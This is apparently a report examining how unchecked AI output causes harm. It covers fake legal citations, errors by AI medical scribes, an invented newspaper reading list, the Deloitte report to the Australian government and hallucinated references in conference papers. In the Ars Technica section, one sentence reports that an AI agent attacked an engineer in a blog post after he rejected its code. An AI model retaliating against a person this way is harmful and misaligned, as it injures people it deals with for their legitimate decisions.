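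In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, the barrister Matthew Lee (2026) reported that his UK tracker had reached 100 cases in October 2026. His tracker uses different rules from Charlotin's and includes suspected cases as well as confirmed ones, so comparing the two figures would be weak evidence of whether British lawyers are more careful than others.

Charlotin's total also includes real authorities cited for propositions they do not support, which appear in 933 of the 2,203 matters, or 42%. Lawyers misread cases long before AI, but a model can produce such errors quickly.

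The number of recorded cases is roughly a product of five things:

recorded cases = F × u × e × d × w

Here F is the number of court filings, u is the share written with AI, e is the share of those that contain a false citation when filed, d is the chance that the opponent or the court notices, and w is the chance that the judge then writes about it. Only e reflects how carefully people check, and it also depends on how often the models are wrong.

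If AI use doubles and the chance of detection rises from 40% to 60%, the count triples without anyone becoming more careless. If people also became careful enough to halve e, the count would still rise by half. Increases in use and detection are both plausible, because more lawyers now use AI, judges have learned to look for invented cases, and Charlotin has built an automatic citation checker. The rising total shows that the problem persists despite years of publicity, but not whether the average lawyer using AI checks less than in 2023.

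A large share of the cases do not involve lawyers. When Pfefferkorn downloaded the US entries in October 2025, 160 concerned people representing themselves, more than the 114 cases in her analysis of lawyers. The magistrate judge in Davis searched quickly for similar federal cases from August 2025 and found at least eleven, only three of them involving filings by attorneys. People without a lawyer may have no access to a legal database and no training in using one, so their errors are weak evidence about checks in professional offices.

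### Small firms and workload

Pfefferkorn's 114 cases involved 129 firms, counting a firm again each time it appeared. Of these, 50.4% were solo practices and 39.5% had two to 25 lawyers. Only two had more than 1,000. She sometimes had to guess whether a lawyer worked alone, but wrong guesses are unlikely to change the overall pattern.

Overworked lawyers in small offices may skip checks because they have no time, but that conclusion depends on what share of filings small firms produce. Pfefferkorn suggests that AI must seem like a godsend to these lawyers. She also describes the profession as "dominated by small and solo practices", but gives no figure. If small firms produce 90% of the filings that could have entered the database, one would expect 90% of the cases to come from them.

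The relative rate is the odds of a small firm among the cases divided by the odds among all comparable filings. Small firms account for 90% of the cases, so the odds there are 90/10, or 9. If they produce 75% of comparable filings, the odds among filings are 75/25, or 3, and a small firm's filing is three times as likely as a larger firm's to end up in the database. If they produce 95%, the odds among filings are 19, and a small firm's filing is only about half as likely to. The comparison should use filings rather than firms or lawyers, because one large firm may file as many briefs as hundreds of solo practitioners.

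Even a threefold difference would not show that workload was the cause. A lawyer working alone has no *second reader*, a second person who must approve the material before release. Small offices may also pay for fewer research tools. The lawyers in Mata said that Schwartz turned to ChatGPT because their limited subscription made federal cases hard to find. Among the 34 cases in Pfefferkorn's sample that named a tool, 18 involved some version of ChatGPT. The lack of a second reader and limited research tools would each raise the number of false citations even in an office with a light caseload.

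Some filers' errors may also be more likely to be detected. In 56% of Pfefferkorn's cases the false citations came from the plaintiff's side, and in 31% from the defence. Plaintiffs' lawyers may use AI more or check less, but they may also face better-funded opponents who look up every case. Large firms may have more chances to catch an error internally, or to correct it before a judge writes about it in a decision. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to look up every citation in a random sample of briefs from firms of each size, and record how many cases each lawyer was handling.

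## Medical notes, messages and scan readings

Usually nobody is looking for errors in a patient's record, whereas the opposing side in a court case gains by finding a false citation. The clinician who signed the note has moved on to other patients, and colleagues who open it later tend to assume it is right. Evidence on unchecked medical text therefore comes mostly from experiments and audits, plus a few errors that patients happened to notice.

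### From the consultation to the record

An *AI scribe* is software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of 57 studies, describes the usual steps. Speech recognition turns the recording into a transcript, and a language model condenses it into a draft. The clinician reviews and approves the draft, which then enters the patient's record. AI scribes can also produce referrals and letters to the patient from the same recording. Other tools summarise letters from hospitals or draft replies to patients' messages. People who were not at the consultation later use what the clinician approved to make decisions.

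Condensing a conversation can introduce errors even when the transcript is perfect. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes. In one test scenario, recounted in SmarterArticles' *The Third Listener* (2026), a clinician suggested a thumb splint, then chose a wrist brace instead. The scribe's note recorded the splint as applied. The entry looks plausible on its own, so a clinician could catch the error only by remembering the conversation or checking the recording.

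O'Kane and colleagues note that some products automatically delete the audio and transcript of an appointment. This protects privacy, and they recommend it where appropriate. But the clinician can then check the note only against memory, which is unreliable after a day of similar appointments.

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports a two-month pilot at the University of California, Davis, in which physicians rated 356 AI drafts from their own clinics. Physicians found that 18% of the drafts left out something they would have included and 11.5% contained invented information. In 19 drafts, or 5.3%, an error could have caused serious harm if nobody corrected it. One draft included a false diagnosis of diabetes, and another included an instruction for a patient with ankle pain to start taking aspirin. Physicians could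 report only the errors they noticed, so the true rates may be higher.

The scribe's vendor also supplied editing data for 960 notes. Physicians left 14.9% of them unedited and changed a median of 9% of the words. Some physicians changed 2% of the words on average, and others more than two-thirds. These figures don't show how many notes were checked. Physicians had no concerns about 68% of the drafts they rated, so a careful reader could have left far more than 14.9% unedited. A physician may also have edited a note without checking it, as an experiment with patient messages showed.

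### Twenty doctors and four wrong drafts

In 2025 Joshua Biro and colleagues published a simulation in which 20 primary care physicians from the Baltimore and Washington area answered 18 patient messages. Each message came with an AI-drafted reply that the physician could edit before sending. Four of the drafts contained errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists. One draft misspelled the name of a medicine, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, one missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and one treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

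PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that 20 physicians missed, on average, 66.6% of the four wrong drafts. At least 13 physicians missed each one, and only one dealt with all four. Between 35% and 45% sent each wrong draft unedited.

In a survey afterwards, 95% of the physicians nevertheless agreed that the drafts were helpful, 90% that they were trustworthy, 80% that they reduced mental workload and 75% that they were safe to use. So 15 of the 20 considered the drafts safe, although 19 had just sent at least one error to a fictional patient. Their opinion had some basis, since 14 of the 18 drafts were sound. But the survey suggests that a hospital cannot learn whether its staff are catching errors by asking them what they think of the tool.

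The figures also show that editing a draft is different from checking it. Physicians missed about 67% of the errors but sent only 35% to 45% of the wrong drafts unedited. In the other missed cases, roughly a fifth to a third of all wrong drafts, they edited the draft but left the error in. A vendor counting edited words would record those replies as reviewed.

In the worst of these misses, the child's message described textbook signs of ketoacidosis, and 15 of the 20 physicians did not act on them, a clear omission error. Lack of access to a source cannot explain this, because a physician needed only the message and ordinary medical knowledge to see that the draft was wrong.

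It is less clear how much of this the AI caused, because no group answered the messages without drafts. A physician writing alone would be very unlikely to make the same spelling mistake, but might have overlooked the blood clot. Biro and colleagues suggested that vigilance dropped because most drafts were fine. That may be part of the reason, but 22% of the drafts were wrong, far more than the 1% target rate at which people in visual search experiments miss so many targets. The researchers also raised burnout and workload as possible reasons, but the experiment did not vary either, so it offers no evidence on time pressure.

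### A false diabetes diagnosis in London

An error can enter the record even after someone notices it. In 2025 a healthy man in his twenties in London received an invitation to a diabetic eye screening, although he had never had diabetes. Nolan (2025), in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, traced the mistake to a summary by Annie, a tool that helps general practices process incoming documents. The man had gone to hospital with severe tonsillitis, but the summary left this out and described chest pain, probable heart disease and type 2 diabetes, with a list of medicines and doses. It named the hospital as "Health Hospital", at 456 Care Road in "Health City".

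Matthew Noble, a doctor speaking for the National Health Service (NHS), told Nolan that a member of staff had spotted the error and started correcting it, but was then distracted and saved the original version. Noble called this a "one-off case of human error" and said that a human had to review every document before filing it. The false entry presumably led to the screening invitation, though Nolan could not confirm the link. A nurse questioned the diagnosis the next day, when the man came in for a blood test he had already booked.

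By Noble's account, automation bias played no part. The reviewer distrusted the summary, had a source to compare it with and found the error. The check failed when the summary was saved, because the false version was still available and one wrong choice could file it. Interruptions are common in a busy practice, but Noble did not describe the reviewer's workload, so the case is also weak evidence for time pressure. Another NHS employee told Nolan that such slips are "fairly inevitable" when a system produces completely inaccurate summaries. That is fair as arithmetic, because even if reviewers very rarely slip, some errors will get through when there are enough false drafts to correct.

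### Errors that patients found

The London patient was lucky that a nurse asked. Other patients have caught errors by reading their own notes. In July, Healthwatch England, the statutory watchdog for patients, published *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026), which drew on 44 stories people had sent in. It reported "multiple stories" of patients noticing errors that a health professional had missed.

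The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* describes several of the watchdog's cases. A test result had read "null demyelination", meaning no sign of a type of nerve damage that occurs in multiple sclerosis. The scribe left out "null" and recorded the patient as having the disease. Another scribe replaced a prescribed drug with a similarly named one. A third left out a consultant's instruction to get a repeat prescription for migraine medicine, and a fourth wrote that a doctor had told a patient to continue taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed.

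Patients can check a letter against the consultation because they were there, but this check has large gaps. They will notice a disease they don't have more easily than a wrong dose or a missing examination finding. The person who told Healthwatch England about a misdiagnosis, probably the demyelination case, noticed it because they were a healthcare professional. Patients may also not know that there is anything to look for. Of 2,795 people in Healthwatch's poll who had had an appointment in the past year, nearly 90% were unaware of any scribe. Many of those appointments probably didn't involve one, but the number cannot be determined from the poll.

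The 44 people chose to come forward, so their stories show that such errors happen but not how often. Healthwatch England says it is unclear whether scribes make more errors than clinicians who write their own notes. Notes written by people are poor in some respects. O'Kane and colleagues cite a finding that half of the patient problems that came up in nurses' conversations never reached the record. They also cite a finding that AI summaries omitted less than clinicians' summaries but contained more irrelevant and invented material. A scribe could therefore improve the average record and still introduce false diagnoses that no clinician would have written.

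### What human review removed from dictated notes

O'Kane and colleagues also give the most encouraging figure on human review, writing that it reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. These percentages are the shares of notes with at least one such error, and they come from *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018), which examined 217 notes that doctors at two US health organisations dictated in 2016. Zhou and colleagues counted an error as clinically significant if it could plausibly change how a reader interprets the note and so affect the patient's care.

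| Stage | Notes with a clinically significant error | Clinically significant errors in total |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition output | 138 (63.6%) | 468 |
| After a transcriptionist's edit | 32 (14.7%) | 41 |
| After the doctor's signature | 17 (7.8%) | 21 |

Most of the improvement came before the doctors saw the notes. Professional transcriptionists, whose job was to correct the text, reduced the errors by 91%, and the doctors then removed about half of the rest. An AI scribe normally sends its draft straight to the doctor, so the fall from 63.6% to 7.8% is weak evidence of how well that arrangement works. Doctors working alone might remove more than half of the errors, since the easy ones would still be there, but Zhou and colleagues did not test this.

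The errors of 2016 were also easier to see. The software turned "follow up in 3 to 5" days into "neck veins are evaluated" and "serial" into "cereal". A reader can catch some of these mistakes without checking a source, because the sentence makes no sense. The errors that reviewers missed looked more like those of today's scribes. One doctor dictated a prescription for the opioid oxycodone, to be taken every four hours as needed. The software dropped "as needed", and neither the transcriptionist nor the doctor put it back.

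Even with these differences, the study is good evidence that people can clean up machine-written notes when they have the time and the duty to do it, as the transcriptionists did. A doctor who uses a scribe also has the duty, but the tool is meant to save the doctor's time.

### Time saved and time spent checking

O'Kane and colleagues report that clinicians in simulations took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft note. They cite two studies from 2025 for this figure: a case report by Biro and colleagues on testing scribes through simulation, and a comparison of scribes by Darran Foo and colleagues in Australia. Foo's study used only five consultations, according to The Medical Republic's *AI scribes outperform human scribe in RACGP study* (2025), so the 4.5-minute average is a rough guide.

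At 4.5 minutes per note, a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would spend 90 minutes editing AI drafts. Suppose the doctor would need six minutes to write each note by hand. Editing the draft properly then saves 1.5 minutes, while signing it after a 30-second glance saves 5.5. Nearly three-quarters of that larger saving comes from cutting the review. The six-minute figure is invented, and proper editing would save a larger share of the time on long notes, but the example shows why a hospital should be wary of time savings if it hasn't measured how carefully staff review the drafts.

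Measured time savings are modest. O'Kane and colleagues found that most studies reported less time spent on notes, but few had control groups. In a randomised trial of two AI scribes, only one did better than usual care. Studies found savings more consistently when the researchers had financial ties to the product. In *Ambient AI in Primary Care*, a 2025 survey of British general practitioners, 80% of the 141 who used scribes said they spent less time on documentation, and 32% said errors occurred often or always.

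Hospitals may also use the saved time for something other than checking. Healthwatch England cites a study of nine NHS services in London in which scribes shortened appointments and allowed the services to see more patients. Seeing more patients is a benefit, but it also creates more drafts to review.

AI drafts save even less time on patient messages. Researchers at New York University found that they cut clinicians' reply time by about 20 seconds, or 7%, according to TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*. Checking one detail in a patient's record could easily take longer. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 health professionals in New York and found that they used only 19.4% of the drafts. The software drafted replies to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered,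 which gave staff more text to read. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found inconsistent time savings across 35 studies of such drafts, although many clinicians felt less burdened.

A much-quoted study from Dartmouth College in New Hampshire, *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026), estimated how much editing AI-drafted replies to patients would need, but did not time anyone. It used about 144,000 of 146,000 conversations between patients and doctors to train models, and tested drafts on sets of 100 to 300 messages. A language model compared each draft with a clinician's own reply and estimated what the clinician would have to add and delete. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) nevertheless reports, in describing this research, that doctors may spend more time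 editing AI drafts than they would need to write the replies.

The best models would have reduced this editing by 25% to 26%. Seegmiller and colleagues' measure works roughly like this:

reduction in edits = 2 × matching sentences / (sentences in the draft + sentences in the clinician's reply)

If the draft has ten sentences, the clinician's reply has four, and two of them match, the clinician deletes eight sentences and adds two, which makes ten edits. A completely useless draft would have needed 14, so the reduction is 4/14, or about 29%. This measure compares the draft with a useless one, not with a blank page, on which the clinician would write only four sentences. A draft with a 25% reduction could therefore waste the clinician's time, but it could also save some, since deleting a sentence is quicker than writing one.

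A draft that needs edits isn't necessarily wrong, because doctors answer the same message differently. When Seegmiller and colleagues used one clinician's reply as the draft for another, it reduced the edits by only 24%.

Their finding about questions matters more for patient safety. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, while 2% of drafts from small models without special instructions included such questions. In Dartmouth's example, a 32-year-old woman taking medicine for acid reflux wrote that she was constantly nauseous. The AI drafted a reply suggesting that she might need to adjust her diet. The physician deleted this and asked whether she could be pregnant. A doctor who checked only whether the draft's statements were true could have sent it, because the problem was a missing question.

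### Fewer readings in Swedish breast screening

In standard breast screening in Sweden, two radiologists read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that deliberately reduced this human review and measured the effects. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to either double reading or screening with AI. In the AI group, software determined whether one or two radiologists would read each examination and also helped them detect cancers.

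ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) reports that interim results showed a 44% reduction in the radiologists' reading work. If that figure counts individual readings, about 88% of the examinations had one reader instead of two. The researchers tested this reduction against a comparison group, using an outcome they had chosen in advance, whereas in an office a similar cut might happen gradually as busy people stopped doing second reviews.

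That outcome was the rate of *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose between screenings or within two years of the last one, and which include cancers that the readers missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88, with a plausible range of 0.65 to 1.18. Gommers and colleagues had decided to accept the new method if it could not plausibly raise the rate by more than 20%, and it passed narrowly. The trial therefore shows that the reduced reading did not cause many more missed cancers, but it does not establish that the reduced reading prevented any.

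Screening with AI also detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for double reading, with no more false alarms. The gain is statistically significant. With about 53,000 women in each group, the published rates imply roughly 76 more cancers detected at screening in the AI group but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers would probably not have caused symptoms within two years. Finding them early may still help, but the higher detection rate does not mean that the AI prevented 76 dangerous misses.

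False suggestions misled radiologists in the mammogram experiment described earlier, and the AI may have misled some in Sweden too. The Swedish trial cannot show how often this happened, but it measured the net effect on real patients, with the AI's actual error rate and normal work pressure. Its result applies only to this software in this screening programme, so another hospital that cut its readings by 44% with a different tool could not rely on that result.

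Healthwatch North Yorkshire's *AI in NHS care* (2026) reports that in January 2026 NHS England urged health providers to adopt AI notetaking and published a list of 19 suppliers that had certified their own compliance with its requirements. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* says staff must check each note for accuracy before adding it to the record. Ontario's auditor general found that even scribes recommended by the provincial government regularly produced incorrect, incomplete or invented information in tests with two simulated consultations, according to Ars Technica's *Your doctor’s AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* (2026).

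Notes are harder to test than mammograms, because a missed cancer usually comes to light eventually, while a false sentence in a record may never be noticed. A hospital could still keep a sample of recordings, with patients' consent, and compare them with the notes that doctors signed. The University of California, Davis ran its pilot before adopting a scribe more widely, but its physicians rated the drafts rather than the signed notes, so the results do not show how many of the 19 drafts with dangerous errors still contained them when signed.

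## News, commissioned reports and academic papers

A doctor who signs an AI-drafted note is clearly responsible for it, but responsibility in publishing is more divided. A newspaper may buy an article from a company that sells it to several papers, and a government may commission a report from a consultancy. The writer, the supplier, the editor and the buyer can each assume that someone else has checked the facts.

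If a writer, a supplier and a newspaper each look up the facts independently and each catch 70% of the errors, about 3% of the errors (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3) reach print. If the supplier and the newspaper rely on the writer's check instead, 30% reach print. Readers can't tell which happened, because the text passes through the same three parties either way.

### A reading list with ten invented books

On 18 May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times printed a special section called "Heat Index", which recommended 15 books for the summer. Only five existed, according to an NPR count relayed by The Daily Wire. The rest were invented and attributed to real authors, such as a climate novel supposedly by Isabel Allende. Fortune (2025) reported that The Philadelphia Inquirer ran the same section.

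The writer, Marco Buscaglia, had used AI to produce the list. "I can't believe I missed it because it's so obvious," he said in 404 Media's *Chicago Sun-Times Prints AI-Generated Summer Reading List With Books That Don't Exist*. The Sun-Times had licensed the section from King Features, a content distributor owned by the publisher Hearst. Victor Lim, a marketing executive at the newspaper's owner, Chicago Public Media, said that nobody there had reviewed the section and that the company had not reviewed such inserts in the past (404 Media's *Viral AI-Generated Summer Guide Printed by Chicago Sun-Times*). Lim's longer explanation, in Willison's *Chicago Sun-Times Prints AI-Generated Summer Reading List With Books That Don't Exist*, was that the company skipped review "mainly because it's coming from a newspaper publisher" and so made a false assumption.

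Readers posted photos of the list on social media. King Features fired Buscaglia. Chicago Public Media did not charge subscribers for that edition, and its chief executive said it should have told readers that the section came from outside the newsroom, according to Xataka On's *The Chicago Sun-Times Published a Summer Reading List*.

Outsourcing without an assigned checker explains the Sun-Times case better than staff cuts do. Buscaglia described this arrangement when he wrote that the newspapers "trust that the content they purchase is accurate" (WBHM's *How an AI-generated summer reading list got published in major newspapers*). He offered no excuses and took all the blame. Connecticut Public (2025), carrying NPR's report, noted that a fifth of the newspaper's staff had accepted buyouts two months earlier, and included a complaint that such material was replacing trained professionals.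 But the buyouts can't have removed a check that the newspaper had never made on these inserts. Time pressure is still possible, but nobody involved has documented it, and looking up 15 titles in a library catalogue would have taken perhaps half an hour.

### Invented quotations at Ars Technica

The technology site Ars Technica's own staff made a similar error. On 13 February 2026 the site published an article about Scott Shambaugh, an engineer whom an AI agent had attacked in a blog post after he rejected its code. The article included quotations that Shambaugh had never said or written. He pointed this out, and the site took the article down two days later, according to TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes*.

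Benj Edwards, Ars Technica's senior AI reporter, had used an experimental AI tool to extract verbatim quotations from his source material. Briefly's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes* quotes his statement that he was "working from bed with a fever and very little sleep" at the time. The pressure he described was illness rather than a deadline. Illness also leaves a person less able to check, but a later deadline helps only if the person is allowed to use the extra time to recover. Otherwise, a colleague has to take over.

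The task may also have made checking seem unnecessary. A reporter expects some interpretation in a summary but may treat exact quotations as copied text. Shambaugh said the words appeared neither on his blog nor anywhere else (Particle.news' *Ars Technica Retracts Story After AI-Fabricated Quotes Were Attributed to a Source*), so searching the blog for each quotation would have exposed the problem. Edwards said his co-author had no part in the error. A co-author provides a second check on quotations only if one of the two has the job of comparing them with the source.

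Ars Technica's editor said in *Editor's Note* (2026) that the article broke the site's written policy on AI and that a review of recent work had found no other problems. Futurism confirmed that the site later dismissed Edwards.

### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

The best-documented case is a report Deloitte wrote for Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, because the government released emails and letters about it under freedom of information law. In December 2024 the department hired the firm to review the rules and software it uses to penalise welfare recipients who don't meet their obligations. The contract was worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive.

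Emails released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations show a tight schedule for finishing Deloitte's report. On Tuesday 1 July 2025, an official proposed that the department send its comments by the end of Wednesday, and that Deloitte deal with edits and formatting on Thursday and deliver the final report on Friday. The official also listed "formatting issues", including faulty links in 11 footnotes. Eight of the links contained a stray space, and three led to missing pages. So somebody at the department had tried the links, but was looking for broken formatting rather than sources that did not exist.

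In a letter that the Department of Finance released, Deloitte explained how the errors arose. At the end of the project, Deloitte staff had used ChatGPT and an in-house AI tool for two "publishing related tasks": shortening a summary of a court case, and completing and formatting the citations. For the citations, they gave the AI a full list of sources and a style guide. Deloitte had trained everyone on the team to review AI output against source materials. It wrote that staff had reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others.

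Fortune (2025) reported that Chris Rudge, a researcher at Sydney University, noticed the false references and alerted the media. On 22 August, seven weeks after the delivery date, a journalist asked the department about them. Lisa Burton Crawford had confirmed that two of the cited books, of which she was the supposed author, did not exist. Five days later the journalist asked about a quotation from a judge, which the report placed in paragraphs 25 and 26 of a court order that has no such paragraphs.

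The department then compared the citations with their sources. It listed 45 entries for the first 44 footnotes, marking 32 as accurate and 13 as needing review. It could not find the source for four of the 13, while several others had only a wrong date or name. Beside one of the invented books attributed to Crawford, the list identifies Deloitte's reference as a real work that she co-wrote. This suggests that the AI replaced a genuine source with an invented one while completing the citation.

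Deloitte acknowledged that it had not followed its own policy on telling clients about AI use, according to letters released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations. At the department's request, Deloitte refunded the final payment of A$97,587, about 22% of the contract's original value. Deloitte's chief risk officer oversaw a new review of the report, and the firm maintained that the corrections did not affect the report's findings. The department published the new version online on 3 October, with more than a dozen nonexistent references and footnotes removed (Tadros and Karp (2025), in *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report*).

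The timetable was short, but its effect on the checks can only be inferred. Deloitte did not blame the timetable in either letter, and the project had already lasted six months. When the AI was used seems a better explanation. Formatting footnotes looks like clerical work, and people do it when they think the facts are settled. Both organisations then looked over a nearly finished document, and the department had paid Deloitte for assurance it could rely on.

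### Reports without a client

Deloitte soon faced another accusation. According to *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025), a healthcare report the firm wrote for a Canadian province cited several fake studies under the names of real researchers.

Consultancies have had the same trouble with reports they publish to attract business, which no client has to approve. KPMG released a report about AI agents in October 2025 (Sherman, *Report on AI use in business rife with AI hallucinations*, 2026). It withdrew the report in June 2026 after the bank UBS, Britain's National Health Service and others said its claims about their use of AI were untrue (Constantin, *KPMG pulled its AI report*, 2026). PwC published several reports with fabricated citations between 2024 and 2026, according to TechRadar's *PwC left red-faced after being caught using AI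 hallucinations and fake citations*. Some were meant to win consulting work in the Middle East (The Irish Times, *PwC published ‘thought leadership’ reports marred by AI hallucinations*, 2026). In November 2026 Accenture was accused of publishing a research paper with as many as 15 invented citations and case studies (Cawley, *Accenture accused of publishing major research full of AI hallucinations*, 2026).

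These cases show that the problem recurs at firms that sell advice on AI, but they don't show why. Without internal emails like those in the Australian case, we cannot tell whether the writers were short of time.

KPMG's report stood for about eight months, while the false citations in the court filings described earlier stood for two weeks at most. A consultancy's reader has less to gain from looking up a footnote than an opposing lawyer does.

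### How researchers counted invented references

Academic papers should be better protected against unchecked AI output, because other experts review them before publication. Large AI conferences are a useful test of how well that review works under a heavy workload. NeurIPS, one of the most prestigious, received 12,343 submissions to its main track in 2023 and 21,575 in 2025, according to *NeurIPS, one of the world’s top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers* (Goldman, 2026).

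GPTZero, which sells a tool for finding invented references, ran the tool on 4,841 papers accepted for NeurIPS 2025 and confirmed at least 100 such references (Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, in *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*). They appeared in at least 53 papers, about 1.1% of those scanned. Each paper had passed three or more reviewers. GPTZero has a commercial interest in finding errors, but academic researchers have reported similar rates.

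Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, examined all 17,842 papers from three major conferences on language technology, ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, in 2024 and 2025. Software extracted about 740,000 references and searched for the titles of those that seemed to come from the field's two main archives. It scored the similarity of two titles as

similarity = 1 − d / (length of the longer title)

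where d is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one title into the other. The software flagged a reference if no title in the databases scored at least 0.9. A 60-character title could therefore have six wrong characters and still pass. The researchers then looked for the flagged references by hand. They found at least one invented reference in 20 papers from 2024 and 275 from 2025, a rise from about 0.3% of papers to 2.6%.

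*GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar method to 56,381 papers from eight AI and computer security conferences. The share with an invalid reference averaged 0.89% from 2020 to 2024 and rose to 1.61% in 2025. Both audits probably undercount, because a reference can pass the test if it pairs a real title with invented authors, or if it names a real paper that does not support the claim it is cited for.

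Fabricated references are less common in medicine, but their rate has also risen. A study in The Lancet found a fabricated reference in one in 2,828 biomedical papers in 2023 and one in 277 in early 2026, according to *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026).

### False alarms and older mistakes

Most flagged references turn out to be real. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of papers on computing education, confirmed only 30 of 464 flagged references as fake.

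| Audit | Flagged by the initial screening | Confirmed by people | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sakai and colleagues | 2,950 papers | 295 papers | 10% |
| Xu and colleagues | 2,530 references | 739 references | 29% |
| *Testing Our Foundations* | 464 references | 30 references | 6% |

Even an accurate tool raises many false alarms when nearly all references are genuine. GPTZero told Goldman that its tool is more than 99% accurate. If a tool wrongly flagged 1% of genuine references, a paper with 39 genuine references, the median number of references in Sakai's audit, would have a 32% chance (1 − 0.99³⁹) of at least one false flag. A conference that rejected every flagged paper would then reject about a third of the papers with perfect references. GPTZero had a person verify each flag. In Xu's audit, 16 people spent about a month on that work.

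Sakai and colleagues confirmed an invented reference in 5% of the papers with one flag, 61% of those with four, and all of those with nine or more. But checking only papers with at least three flags would have missed two-thirds of the affected papers.

A confirmed error also doesn't prove that the author used AI. If the 2020–2024 rate in Xu's audit had continued, more than half of the affected papers in 2025 would have had an invalid reference anyway. Sixteen papers gave the same wrong title for a real study, and Xu and colleagues traced the error to the "cite" button on a website that conferences use to manage reviews. Sakai and colleagues found a nonexistent paper listed in Google Scholar. A match there could have wrongly reassured an author, so opening the paper is a safer check than finding its title in an index.

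### Did overloaded reviewers cause the rise?

Reviewers have little time to check references. ICLR, another leading AI conference, received 76,139 reviews from 18,054 reviewers for its 2026 meeting, or about four each. At 39 references a paper and four minutes a reference, each reviewer would need more than ten hours to look them all up.

Sakai and colleagues argue that time limits and heavy workloads have pushed reviewers to finish quickly, but their figures suggest that workload is not the main reason for the increase. The table covers papers from the main conferences and from Findings, a companion series, and gives the average number of papers per reviewer in the review round linked to each conference.

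| Conference | Papers per reviewer | Papers examined | Papers with an invented reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACL 2024 | 3.7 | 1,916 | 4 (0.2%) |
| EMNLP 2024 | 3.1 | 2,271 | 7 (0.3%) |
| ACL 2025 | 3.9 | 3,086 | 32 (1.0%) |
| EMNLP 2025 | 3.2 | 3,214 | 105 (3.3%) |

Reviewers' average workload barely changed between the two EMNLP conferences, while the share of papers with invented references rose about tenfold. Authors were probably submitting many more invented references to reviewers who had never routinely looked for them. However, average workload is a crude measure, because organisers also lowered the qualifications they required of reviewers, and reviewers may have spent less time on each paper.

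Xu and colleagues' survey of 94 researchers supports the idea that nobody takes responsibility for checking references. Of the 30 who answered as reviewers, 77% said they did not check references thoroughly, and 80% had never suspected a fake one. Among all respondents, 91.5% held authors mainly responsible for accurate citations and 3.2% held reviewers responsible. Yet 41.5% admitted pasting in ready-made references without checking them. The sample is small and the answers are self-reported, so the percentages are rough. Xu and colleagues also suggest that authors skip checks because of time pressure, but their main findings concern habits and responsibility, not deadlines.

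### The conferences' replies

The NeurIPS board told Goldman that it had instructed reviewers in 2025 to flag hallucinations. It added that incorrect references did not necessarily invalidate a paper's content, since an author might have given a model a partial citation and asked it to format the reference. This explanation is plausible, because Deloitte staff gave an AI much the same task and got invented books. But it also suggests that the references were not properly checked, since an author who compared the formatted list with the original sources would have noticed the errors.

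Some academics thought the board was too relaxed. In *Machine learning research is not serious research* (2026), a blogger named Jessica mocked the reply and asked whether conferences should retract such papers or let authors correct them. Sakai and colleagues favour correction because the mistake can be innocent and reviewers accepted the papers for their substance.

Other organisers chose to reject papers. ICLR ran an automatic check on its 2026 submissions and found that it had a "significant false positive rate". It flagged, for example, a real paper whose foreign title the authors had translated into English. At least three people therefore examined each flagged submission before ICLR rejected any, and authors could appeal. ACL checked the final versions of papers it had already accepted for 2026 and rejected more than 100 for citing nonexistent work, after its experts had confirmed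 each case by hand. The organisers later decided that the authors would have to resubmit through the normal process.

In its 2026 handbook, NeurIPS calls hallucinated citations a violation of its code of conduct and makes authors responsible for every reference. It also bars late reviewers from seeing the reviews of their own papers until they finish reviewing or until shortly before the reply period ends. Organisers can also punish grossly negligent reviews, but a late review is much easier to notice than a reference that nobody looked up.

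## Software changes released without adequate review

Automated tests give programmers a safeguard that lawyers, doctors and journalists lack. A computer can run hundreds of tests on new code in minutes, and it tests the hundredth change of the day as thoroughly as the first. This should make unchecked output rarer in software than elsewhere, but tests cover only what somebody thought to test, so a person still has to judge the rest.

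### From generation to monitoring

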